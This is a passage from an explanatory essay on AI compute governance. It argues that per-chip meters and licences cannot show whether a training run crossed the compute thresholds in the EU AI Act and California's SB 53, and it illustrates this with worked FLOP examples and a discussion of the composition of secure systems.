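# Why per-chip guarantees do not add up to limits on AI training clusters

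## Chips, clusters and the rules that refer to them

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a model only if training it took more than a set amount of computation. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed building functions into processors to check or enforce compliance with such rules. But the laws refer to a training run, which is the whole computation that produces one trained model, and a large run occupies thousands of processors for months. A function inside one processor can count only the arithmetic that processor performs.

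Suppose a rule applies to training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An operator keeps ten thousand AI chips busy for twenty weeks, and each performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a recent data-centre chip sustains in training. At the end, the counter on each chip reads 1.2 × 10^22, about one eight-thousandth of the limit, but together the chips have performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The counters would read the same whether all the chips trained one model, which would exceed the limit, or half trained one model and half another, in which case each run would use 6 × 10^25 operations and stay below it.

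### From chip to data centre

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. A server typically holds four or eight accelerators and one or two general-purpose processors, the host CPUs, which start programs and feed in data. Servers sit in racks, cabinets that also supply power and cooling. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so they can work on one job, and it may fill a few racks or several halls. A data centre is the building or campus that houses one or more clusters.

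Links between chips generally get slower with distance. In servers with Nvidia's H100 GPU, introduced in 2022, a direct connection called NVLink moves data between neighbouring chips about nine times as fast as the usual network card moves it to another server. Some newer designs extend the fast links across a whole rack, so 72 GPUs can exchange data almost as if they shared one server.

A cluster has no physical boundary like a server's case or a rack's frame. Its extent depends on cables, switches and settings, and the operator can change the settings without touching the hardware. No ordinary component has information about how the whole cluster is connected. A host CPU has information only about its own server's connections, and network cards and switches only about the devices plugged directly into them, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying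 Responsible AI Development* (2025). The operator's management software has broader information, but an outsider can rely on it only as far as they trust the operator.

### How a training run uses many chips

A neural network is a series of layers, and each layer consists mainly of matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program passes examples through the layers, measures the error in the output, and works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. The list of these effects is called the gradient. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

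Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. To multiply an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a whole run. For language models a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward, which makes two operations, and in about four on the way back. (Where a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.) A model of 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of each of the two smaller runs in the example above. One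 chip at 10^15 operations a second would take some 1,900 years over it, and the parameters would not fit in its memory.

Developers split the work in two basic ways. In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and process different examples. Group i computes a gradient g_i, the groups exchange results over the network to form the average, (g_1 + … + g_n)/n, and every group applies that average, so the copies remain identical. In model parallelism, the chips within a group divide a single copy among themselves. They can do this through pipeline parallelism, where one chip holds the first few layers and passes its output to the chip with the next few. They can also use tensor parallelism, where the developer splits a matrix W into blocks of columns, W_1 and W_2. Since XW is XW_1 and XW_2 side by side, two chips can each compute half of the product and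 then combine the halves.

Large runs use all of these at once. Ten thousand chips might form 125 copies of a model, each spread over ten servers that hold successive layers, with the eight chips in each server sharing every matrix. Each chip performs ordinary matrix multiplications and sends or receives numbers between them. Many chips never handle the training text, because only the first stage of a pipeline receives it. If the developer doubled the number of copies and gave each as many examples as before, the only change for a given chip would be that the averaged gradient came from 250 copies instead of 125. Its multiplications would have the same shapes and take the same number of operations per step.

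### Signed reports and those who check them

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into computing hardware to report on or restrict how that hardware is used. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards and switches, as well as accelerators, as relevant hardware. They note that some mechanisms might need only new firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) on existing equipment.

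Many of the proposals rely on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and state, which an outsider can check. The device first creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the outsider obtains the public key before any measurement takes place. The device then records something, such as the firmware it has loaded or the number of clock cycles it has run, and signs the record with the private key. The outsider can then use the public key to confirm that the record came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature does not show whether the device measured correctly.

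The prover is the party that operates the chips and makes claims about them. The verifier is the party that checks those claims, and could be a regulator, an auditor or a rival state. A claim about a whole run requires an aggregation layer, which combines the signed records of many individual chips into a statement about a workload. This layer can be a device, a program, a company or a public authority.

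Genuine records can still mislead if some are missing. If the operator of the ten thousand chips used them all to train one model but handed over records for only five thousand, every signature would be valid and the sum would be 6 × 10^25, well below the limit. O'Gara and colleagues therefore argue that a verifier needs to know how the operator configured the cluster and which devices belonged to it, or the operator can report selectively.

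### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one suited to many tasks) above that threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Article 51(3) allows for changes to the threshold but contains no formula for them. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement started a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. An amending regulation of May 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the European Commission's AI Office was still due to begin enforcing those on general-purpose models that August, as Xinhua reported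 in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

California's threshold is ten times the European one. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model using 10^26 operations, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports both figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A training run of 6 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the European presumption but outside the Californian definition.

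California is still settling how its law will work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the design choices of the implementation phase. The state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The 10^26 threshold has a federal precedent. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations and had a separate reporting rule for large clusters. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari observes that both European and American rules have relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that neither jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check whether those figures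 are accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Meters on the chips are one possible way to do this, though Ansari classes them as still needing research and development.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

Legislators care about what a model can do, but capability is hard to measure before the model exists, so they count the operations used to train it. Scaling laws link operations to capability. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's performance improves along a regular curve, a power law, as its developers add computation, data and parameters. Developers acted on the finding, and by an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite, the compute used in the largest training runs more than quadrupled every year over the decade before 2025.

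Compute also has practical advantages for regulators. According to Ansari, it is detectable, because large runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a government can restrict who obtains advanced chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to the figures in O'Gara and colleagues, so a rule aimed at them would affect only a tiny share of chips.

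Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably fewer. Better algorithms made this possible. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

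The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Kaplan does not call it unimportant. But laboratories use much of it to run experiments and generate training data, and at least the experiments don't count toward the total for any one released model. A company's total compute use can therefore grow faster or slower than its largest training run.

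Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations in the rules for large developers, 机器之心 reports, whereas Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended raising the European one to 10^26. The choice greatly affects any hardware-based check. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, ten thousand chips reach 10^26 in about four months, and a thousand chips reach 10^25 in the same time. A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also many smaller clusters with more owners, whose records somebody would have to combine.

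### What each property belongs to

Rules on AI hardware and AI models concern at least four kinds of property, and each belongs to a different object.

| Property | Object it belongs to | Where rules or proposals use it | What one chip's record can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and possession | Chip | Export controls | Evidence about that chip |
| Size | Cluster | Proposed limits on connected chips | The chip's own direct connections |
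| Total compute | Training run | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | The chip's own operations |
| Identity | Model | Duties attached to a particular model | Traces of the part of the job that the chip handled |

Location and possession are the simple case because they can be checked one chip at a time. To find out whether any of a thousand exported chips has left the permitted country, an authority can check each one, and the results need no further interpretation. Cluster size depends on how chips are connected to each other, so it changes when the operator connects more of them, even if nothing about the existing chips changes. Total compute depends on which operations served the same training run. A run can stop and resume on different hardware, and one cluster can host several runs in a week. Identifying a model also requires linking the computation to the parameter file it produced, and the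 legal duties apply to the model. Capability, which the compute thresholds are a proxy for, is also a property of the model.

A change in training methods would also affect the two kinds of mechanism differently. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites over slow links. If these methods become good enough for models with dangerous capabilities, O'Gara and colleagues expect them to most weaken workload reports and limits on cluster size, because a verifier would struggle to establish the effective cluster's size. They expect less effect on location checks and on licences that a chip needs in order to run, both of which concern a single chip, whatever other chips it is working with.

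## What a meter or licence on one chip can guarantee

Engineers have proposed two kinds of control that work on a single accelerator chip. A meter records how much computing the chip has done and lets an outsider check the figure. A licence gives the chip a computing allowance and stops or slows it once the allowance runs out. A verifier with a sound meter knows how much computing the chip did, while an authority that issues licences knows only the upper limit.

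### From a counter to a signed record

Metering starts with a counter, a circuit that records how many times a certain event happens on the chip. Accelerators already have performance counters, which engineers use to find faults and bottlenecks in programs. According to a RAND study that Ansari cites, those on Nvidia's H100 track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic over the chip's links.

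Compute laws refer to operations, so a count of additions and multiplications matches them most closely, but clock cycles are simpler to count. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose cycles for a licensing design because every AI chip can track them, and because a chip probably has several clocks whose readings its firmware could compare for signs of tampering. The clock also runs while a chip waits for data, so multiplying the cycle count by the most operations the chip can perform per cycle gives only an upper limit on the operations performed.

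Users can reset today's performance counters, so the readings are poor evidence. A secure meter needs a counter that can only go up and keeps its value when the power goes off. Memory that survives a power cut is slow to write and wears out with frequent use, so the chip cannot update it for each of 10^15 operations a second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails.

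A protected component then reads the counter. This can be a cryptographic module, which is a small separate circuit that stores keys and does little except encrypt and sign, or a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a shielded part of a processor that runs whole programs. The module is simpler and therefore easier to verify, but it signs whatever number reaches it, so designers must also protect its connection to the counter.

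The component then signs the reading, as in any attestation. Ideally the chip generates its own private key, because a key copied in at the factory has already existed outside the chip. A registry links the matching public key to a particular chip and its owner. The verifier can also send a random number, called a nonce, for the chip to include in the signed message, so that an operator cannot submit an old reading as a new one.

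Suppose a verifier requests a signed reading from one chip in the ten-thousand-chip cluster described earlier, and another a week later. The chip performs 10^15 operations a second, so the second reading is about 6 × 10^20 higher than the first. Both signatures match the registered key. If the chip is sound, the verifier knows that it performed about 6 × 10^20 operations in that week.

The record does not show what those operations were for. They could have served one training run, two customers in turn, or users' queries to a finished model. More counters would narrow the possibilities a little. A high share of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) is typical of AI work, and heavy traffic on the links suggests that the chip was working with others. But a traffic counter adds up bytes without identifying the devices that sent or received them. O'Gara and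 colleagues accept that auditors may need more than trusted output from one chip to judge whether the combined activity of many chips breaks a rule. They list joint reporting by TEEs on many chips as a research topic.

### How offline licensing works

In a 2024 report on technical alternatives to export restrictions, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a scheme called offline licensing. A licence specifies an amount of computing, a meter on the chip tracks how much of it the chip has used, and a throttle limits the chip when the amount runs out. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip can check a licence without any connection to the licensing authority.

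Petrie worked out a version that needs only new firmware:

1. When it starts up, the chip searches its memory for a licence file. The file contains a device ID, a licence number, an allowance in clock cycles and the regulator's signature.
2. The chip checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
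3. It records the licence number in permanent memory, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the clock runs. At zero the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a recent accelerator, it would last just under a week. Under the more general RAND scheme, a chip without a licence could keep running, either at reduced capacity or without a single function, such as fast memory transfers.

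To renew licences, the owner sends the regulator a list of device IDs, by email if necessary, with any details the regulator requires about the owner, location or purpose. The regulator can refuse. A stolen chip would soon stop working, and if an inspection found chips missing, the regulator could withhold their licences.

The regulator also has to choose the size of the allowance. Smaller allowances let it halt chips faster in an emergency, because they run out sooner once it stops issuing licences. But chips then need more licences, and each one takes up a little permanent memory. Petrie guesses that existing chips have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before it receives more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a secure clock on the chip, so that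 licences can expire on a set date.

An authority that has issued twenty of these licences to one chip knows that the chip can run for at most 2 × 10^16 cycles on them. It does not know whether the chip used all those cycles, or what it used them for. Even if the authority set the allowance by dividing a total budget among many chips, the licence file would contain nothing linking it to a project or to the other chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests renewing licences only for owners who have given auditors evidence of how they used their chips. That would make licences a way to enforce a broader rule, but the evidence would have to come from another mechanism.

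### Three designs

Ansari compares three ways of building a meter or licence check into an accelerator.

| Design | What an outsider receives | Secret stored on the chip | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Signed counts | Signing key | The operator cannot reset or alter the counts |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Signed counts, or a certificate that the chip kept to a rule | Signing key | Nobody can open the enclosure unnoticed |
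| Many small licence-checking blocks | Requests for more allowance | None in the main version | The chip cannot do useful work without the blocks |

Adapting the existing counters would cost the least, because the circuits are already on the chips. A manufacturer would have to stop users from resetting them and add logic that compares each count with a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined operator, because firmware can access the counters and engineers built them for debugging. It could still work for domestic regulation of cloud companies that cooperate.

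*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second, much simpler processor, called a guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. It would monitor the accelerator and could also enforce rules on it. Accelerator designs are trade secrets, but a small separate processor can have a public design that rival companies or states can all inspect.

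Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data for the guarantee processor: the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. The processor can check these against one another, so it could detect a mismatch if the counters showed an idle week but the chip drew as much power as a busy one. It could also repeat a sample of the calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain 192 identical computing units, so a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could recheck the work of one unit. In a stronger version, all the accelerator's data would pass through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read directly.

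The output can certify that the chip followed a rule without including the underlying figures, so a company would not have to reveal how it trains its models. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules. The processor could also block the accelerator unless it received a firmware update about every three months, which would keep old rules and security flaws from persisting.

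The enclosure is meant to stop the operator from altering any of this by hand. One design has a fine conductive mesh in the walls. Cutting or drilling the mesh changes its electrical properties, and when sensors detect the change, the device erases its private key and can no longer sign reports. The same trigger could permanently disable the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. Heat is a difficulty because Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, while much of the existing research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. An enclosure around a whole rack is probably quicker to design than one around a single chip, but the more chips it contains, the more likely it is that one will fail and technicians will need to open it.

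Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids this by spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a 128-bit nonce from electrical noise, which the owner sends to the authority, and the authority returns a signed licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it lets through and stops the function when the allowance reaches zero.

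The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, which keeps the block under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. To run the chip without a licence, an operator would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control, and repeat this on every chip.

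Checking a signature requires only a public key, so Petrie's main design has no secret on the chip to steal. A meter needs a secret key because it has to sign its own reports. The blocks therefore give the authority stronger control than a meter would, but less information, because it learns only that a chip's blocks have requested more allowance and not what work they let through. Petrie mentions a signed log of that work only as a possible extension, which would presumably require private keys on the chip.

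### How close these mechanisms are to use

In April 2026, Ansari gave on-chip metering a rating for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from the same month, found that full governance functions built into the chip were not yet available for most hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype of their scheme that takes detailed power measurements, but it measures from outside the accelerator and is far from providing a tamper-resistant count of operations.

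Many of the parts needed for on-chip licensing already exist. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes secure boot, which loads only firmware with a valid signature, and rollback protection, which blocks outdated versions. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the essential features for firmware-based licensing, though perhaps not enough secure memory to record many licences. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its server processors. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), Apple's iPhones use hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Unlike these companies, a regulator of AI chips might have to assume that the hardware's owner will spend heavily to defeat the mechanism.

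Firmware would be the fastest way to implement licensing. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but he called these figures rough because the details of the chips are not public. He thought licensing should be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it does not require the chip to distinguish between kinds of work.

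New hardware takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by a different calculation. They allow one to four years to add the mechanism to all leading designs. Judging by past growth in computing power, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale for the previous one to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, chips without the mechanism would drop out of frontier development between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in computing power would push those dates back, because older chips would stay useful for longer.

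Fitting extra components to existing accelerators could save several years. But it would give an operator more opportunity to separate the monitor from the chip, and anyone handling the hardware before the components are fitted could divert some of it.

### What must be trusted

Whether a signed number is true depends on the chip's designers, its firmware, the secrecy of its key and the strength of its enclosure.

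The designer must have built a counter that counts the right events and has no hidden way to change the result. Outsiders can rarely check this on an accelerator whose design is secret, and someone at the factory could also alter the circuit. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of them with the audited design. For guarantee processors, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying them from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on each and comparing the outputs.

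Firmware needs the same trust, because it controls how the chip reads and reports the counter. Secure boot offers no protection if the manufacturer, or an employee acting secretly, signs a version that misreports the count. Firmware can also contain accidental flaws, and a fix only helps chips that have installed it. A verifier therefore needs to know which version each chip is running and which older versions it would still accept.

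The private key must exist only inside the device, because an operator with a copy could sign any figure and the signature would pass every check. For licensing, the regulator's key matters most, since whoever holds it can issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends dividing that power among several independent parties, who would all have to approve each licence.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what it protects. Petrie and Aarne think that for verifying reports of past use, it is enough if tampering leaves traces that an inspector would find. To limit future use, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before a break-in succeeds, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could otherwise break in and keep computing. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than absolute protection. CNAS (2024)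 also called tamper-evident chips a relatively feasible next step, provided that inspectors could visit occasionally.

The best existing enclosures protect small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They could not estimate the cost per device, which would determine whether a state could falsify the records of thousands of chips or only a few.

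## Why chip totals do not give the total for a training run

The compute laws depend on the number of operations that went into one model. Calculating that number from individual chips' meter readings or licensed allowances requires knowing which operations belonged to which training run, and neither meters nor licences record that.

### The missing term

Divide time into short intervals. Let f_i(t) be the number of operations that chip i performs in interval t, and let m_i(t) be the share of them, between 0 and 1, that belongs to a particular run. The compute of that run is

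C = Σ_i Σ_t m_i(t) × f_i(t),

the sum over all chips and all intervals. The counter on chip i adds up only the operations:

F_i = Σ_t f_i(t).

Chip counters don't record which computation belonged to a particular training run, so the membership term m is missing. Adding up the counters of all the chips gives a total F. If the run used only those chips, its total C could be anything from 0 to F. More accurate counters reduce the error in F but don't narrow that range.

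Suppose ten thousand chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days. This is a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, which has a theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10^14, the figure that the European Commission (2025) uses in its guidelines on general-purpose models. At 40% utilisation (the share of the peak that a workload achieves), training runs at just under 4 × 10^14. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip's counter rises by 3.1 × 10^21 and the total is 3.1 × 10^25.

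If all the chips trained one model, that model used three times the European threshold of 10^25. If the operator split them into ten groups of a thousand, and each group trained its own model, each model used 3.1 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. Each of the ten thousand counters shows the same total in both cases. Hourly readings would not distinguish the two cases either, because every chip was busy every hour.

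The readings are ambiguous only when F is above the threshold. If a company has only a thousand such chips and runs them for 90 days, for example, F is 3.1 × 10^24, so no run confined to those chips and those days can have reached 10^25.

### The same cap on every chip

An authority might try to avoid the problem by limiting every chip equally. Suppose the European threshold of 10^25 operations, which in fact only triggers duties, were a hard limit. With ten thousand chips, each would be capped at 10^21 operations, which a chip in the example would use up in 29 days.

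| Use of the chips | Operations per chip | Largest run | Run above 10^25? | Possible under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips train one model for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 chips train ten models for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 40,000 chips train one model for 29 days | 10^21 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The cap prevents the oversized run on ten thousand chips, but it also stops ten permitted runs a third of the way through. An operator with forty thousand chips can still reach four times the limit without any chip exceeding its cap. Extra time has the same effect as extra chips if the cap resets every quarter. The operator can save the partly trained model and resume after each reset, so ten thousand chips can reach 4 × 10^25 within a year.

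Lowering the cap on each chip makes it harder for large clusters to exceed the limit, but it also stops small jobs further below it. To keep every run on up to N chips within a limit T, the cap can be no higher than T/N, so a job on k chips gets at most k/N of the limit. If the authority plans for forty thousand chips, the cap is 2.5 × 10^20 operations per chip. A university with a hundred chips can then perform 2.5 × 10^22 operations, one four-hundredth of what the rule was meant to allow. Its chips would stop after about a week, or after seven hours if the authority plans for a million chips.

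Regulators of rented computing face a similar problem. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports on discussions in a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Several members observed that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be a tenth of the size of the runs that policymakers wanted to control. Cloud companies would then have to compare activity across accounts, and more academic researchers and startups would face logging and identity checks. Other members thought the burden could stay small, since ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less computing than frontier training. That reply is reasonable for monitoring, where a false alarm leads to scrutiny, but it helps less with a cap, where a false alarm would stop the chip.

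### A budget for a closed set of chips

Limits on single chips do guarantee something about a run if an authority controls their sum. Let S be a known set of chips, A_i the total allowance ever issued to chip i, and L the limit on any run. If the allowances add up to no more than L, then for every run that uses only chips in S,

C ≤ Σ F_i ≤ Σ A_i ≤ L.

Each chip stops when its allowance is gone, and the authority chose allowances that add up to at most L. A run cannot contain more operations than the chips performed, so it cannot exceed L. This holds whatever the chips were doing, so nobody needs to know m.

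The authority can also divide L unevenly. It could give a hundred chips 3.1 × 10^21 operations each, enough for 90 days of work, and still have 9.7 × 10^24 left for the other 9,900. That would allow the university's project but leave fewer operations for everyone else. Only three of the ten models in the example would fit within the budget, though each of the ten is far below the limit.

Renewing a budget is harder still, because the operator could spend the new budget on the same model. Ten thousand chips would exhaust a budget of 10^25 in 29 days, and a second budget of the same size would let the operator train that model to 2 × 10^25. The authority could refuse to issue another budget, but then ten thousand working chips would sit idle after a month. Or it could ask for evidence that the next job was a different model, but then it would need information about which work belongs to which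 training run, which the budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

The issuer of allowances is now the aggregation layer, because it keeps a running total and refuses any request that would take the total above L. The chips don't compute this total, so someone who controlled the issuer's ledger or signing key could break the limit while every chip complied with its own licence. Two issuers with separate ledgers could each stay within L and together allow 2L.

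The operator could break the guarantee by using chips that are missing from the list. No single meter can show whether the list is complete, because that depends on all the chips in the world. Ramiah and colleagues' "Global Compute Pause Button", which Ansari describes, combines FLOP caps and offline licensing with chip registries. In such a scheme, the registry would have to provide the complete list.

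Petrie and Aarne require their guarantee processors to communicate confidentially and authenticate one another, so that several can coordinate on guarantees about workloads that use many accelerators. The processors could use these links to pass on records that show both a chip's count and the training run it belongs to.

### How this differs from composing secure parts

AI chips present a different difficulty from the one computer scientists have known about since the 1980s, which is that secure components can form an insecure system.

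Daryl McCullough published the classic result in 1987, in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*. A system that handles both secret and public information should satisfy some form of noninterference, which means roughly that people who see only its public outputs can learn nothing about its secret inputs. McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a plausible version of this property even though the system formed by connecting them does not.

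A simplified form of McCullough's example uses two machines, A and B. Each receives secret messages and sends out secret messages at random. At some point each stops counting and publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. For one machine alone, the announcement reveals nothing about the messages it received, because the random outgoing messages could have made the total odd or even however many came in.

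The machines can be connected so that every message one sends goes to the other, and only A receives secret messages from outside. Both stop counting at the same moment. The messages between them appear in both counts, so the two announcements match if nothing came in from outside. If the announcements differ, an observer knows that an odd number of secret messages arrived, so the combined system leaks even though neither machine did on its own.

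McCullough's solution was to require a stronger property of each part, later known as restrictiveness, which still holds when the parts are connected. A stronger guarantee about counting would not help in the same way with AI chips, because the upper limits on chips already add up: if each chip performs at most A_i operations, the set performs at most the sum of the A_i. In McCullough's example, a full description of both machines and their connections is enough to work out that the combined system leaks, but all ten thousand counter readings are not enough to work out the size of the largest run, because two different histories produce identical readings.

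Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) helps make the distinction exact. It defines a trace as the record of one execution of a system. An ordinary property, such as "the program never divides by zero", is a set of permitted traces, so a checker can judge each trace separately. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so it may depend on how several possible executions compare. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because deciding whether a system leaks secrets requires comparing what the public sees with what it would have seen if the secrets had been different.

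A checker could test a limit on training compute without that machinery if it had a full trace of the cluster, with each operation labelled by the run it served. It would count the operations in each run and see whether any total exceeded 10^25. It would need only the one execution that took place. The limit is a safety property in the technical sense, because a checker can recognise a violation when it happens and nothing later can undo it. However, the verifier receives a shortened trace without the labels.

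### The law decides which operations belong

In the example so far, whether a chip's work belongs to a training run has depended only on what the chip was computing. For a regulator, it also depends on the law. The same calculation can count toward a model's total in one jurisdiction but not in another, or count only because of something the developer did months later.

European Union law counts a model's training compute as "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is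 further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.

| Operations | EU guidelines | SB 53 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Included | Included |
| Developer's later fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model for dangers | Left out | Not mentioned |
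| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a "parent" model for distillation | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model, shows how far the legal total can differ from the physical one. Under the guidelines, a provider must count the operations used to generate the data if the data are not publicly accessible, including the operations for discarded samples. A provider that generates a hundred samples and keeps the best ten must therefore count the operations for all hundred, but it need not count any for a failed data-generation experiment whose results it throws away.

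A chip that generates text for training performs the same kind of operation as a chip that answers a customer's question, and the developer may not decide until later whether to train on the output. Suppose a company stores some of its model's outputs in March and, without publishing them, uses them in July to train a successor. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the computation that produced those outputs was not part of any training run in March but becomes part of one in July, long after the meters signed their reports.

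One operation can also count toward the legal totals of two models. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 operations to produce a private dataset, then trains two models on it, using another 9 × 10^24 operations for each. Each model's legal total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold. The chips performed 2 × 10^25 operations in all, but the two legal totals add up to 2.2 × 10^25. The shares m for different models can thus add up to more than 1, so a regulator cannot simply divide the metered total among the models.

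To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass through the network and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they do this for every layer, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The chips' counters include the repeated operations, but the guidelines leave them out of the model's total. A cluster whose counters show 1.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore have trained a model with a legal total of 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

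The EU's AI Act refers to floating-point operations, while California's SB 53 refers to "integer or floating-point operations", so a meter that ignored integer operations would be incomplete in California. The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

Counting compute is also more complicated when a developer starts from someone else's model. The guidelines generally require a provider to include the compute used to train any existing weights (trained parameters) that it builds into its model. But a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if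 the original model has systemic risk.

Take one of the thousand-chip jobs from the example, with its 3.1 × 10^24 operations:

- If it trained a new model from nothing, the total is 3.1 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk does not apply.
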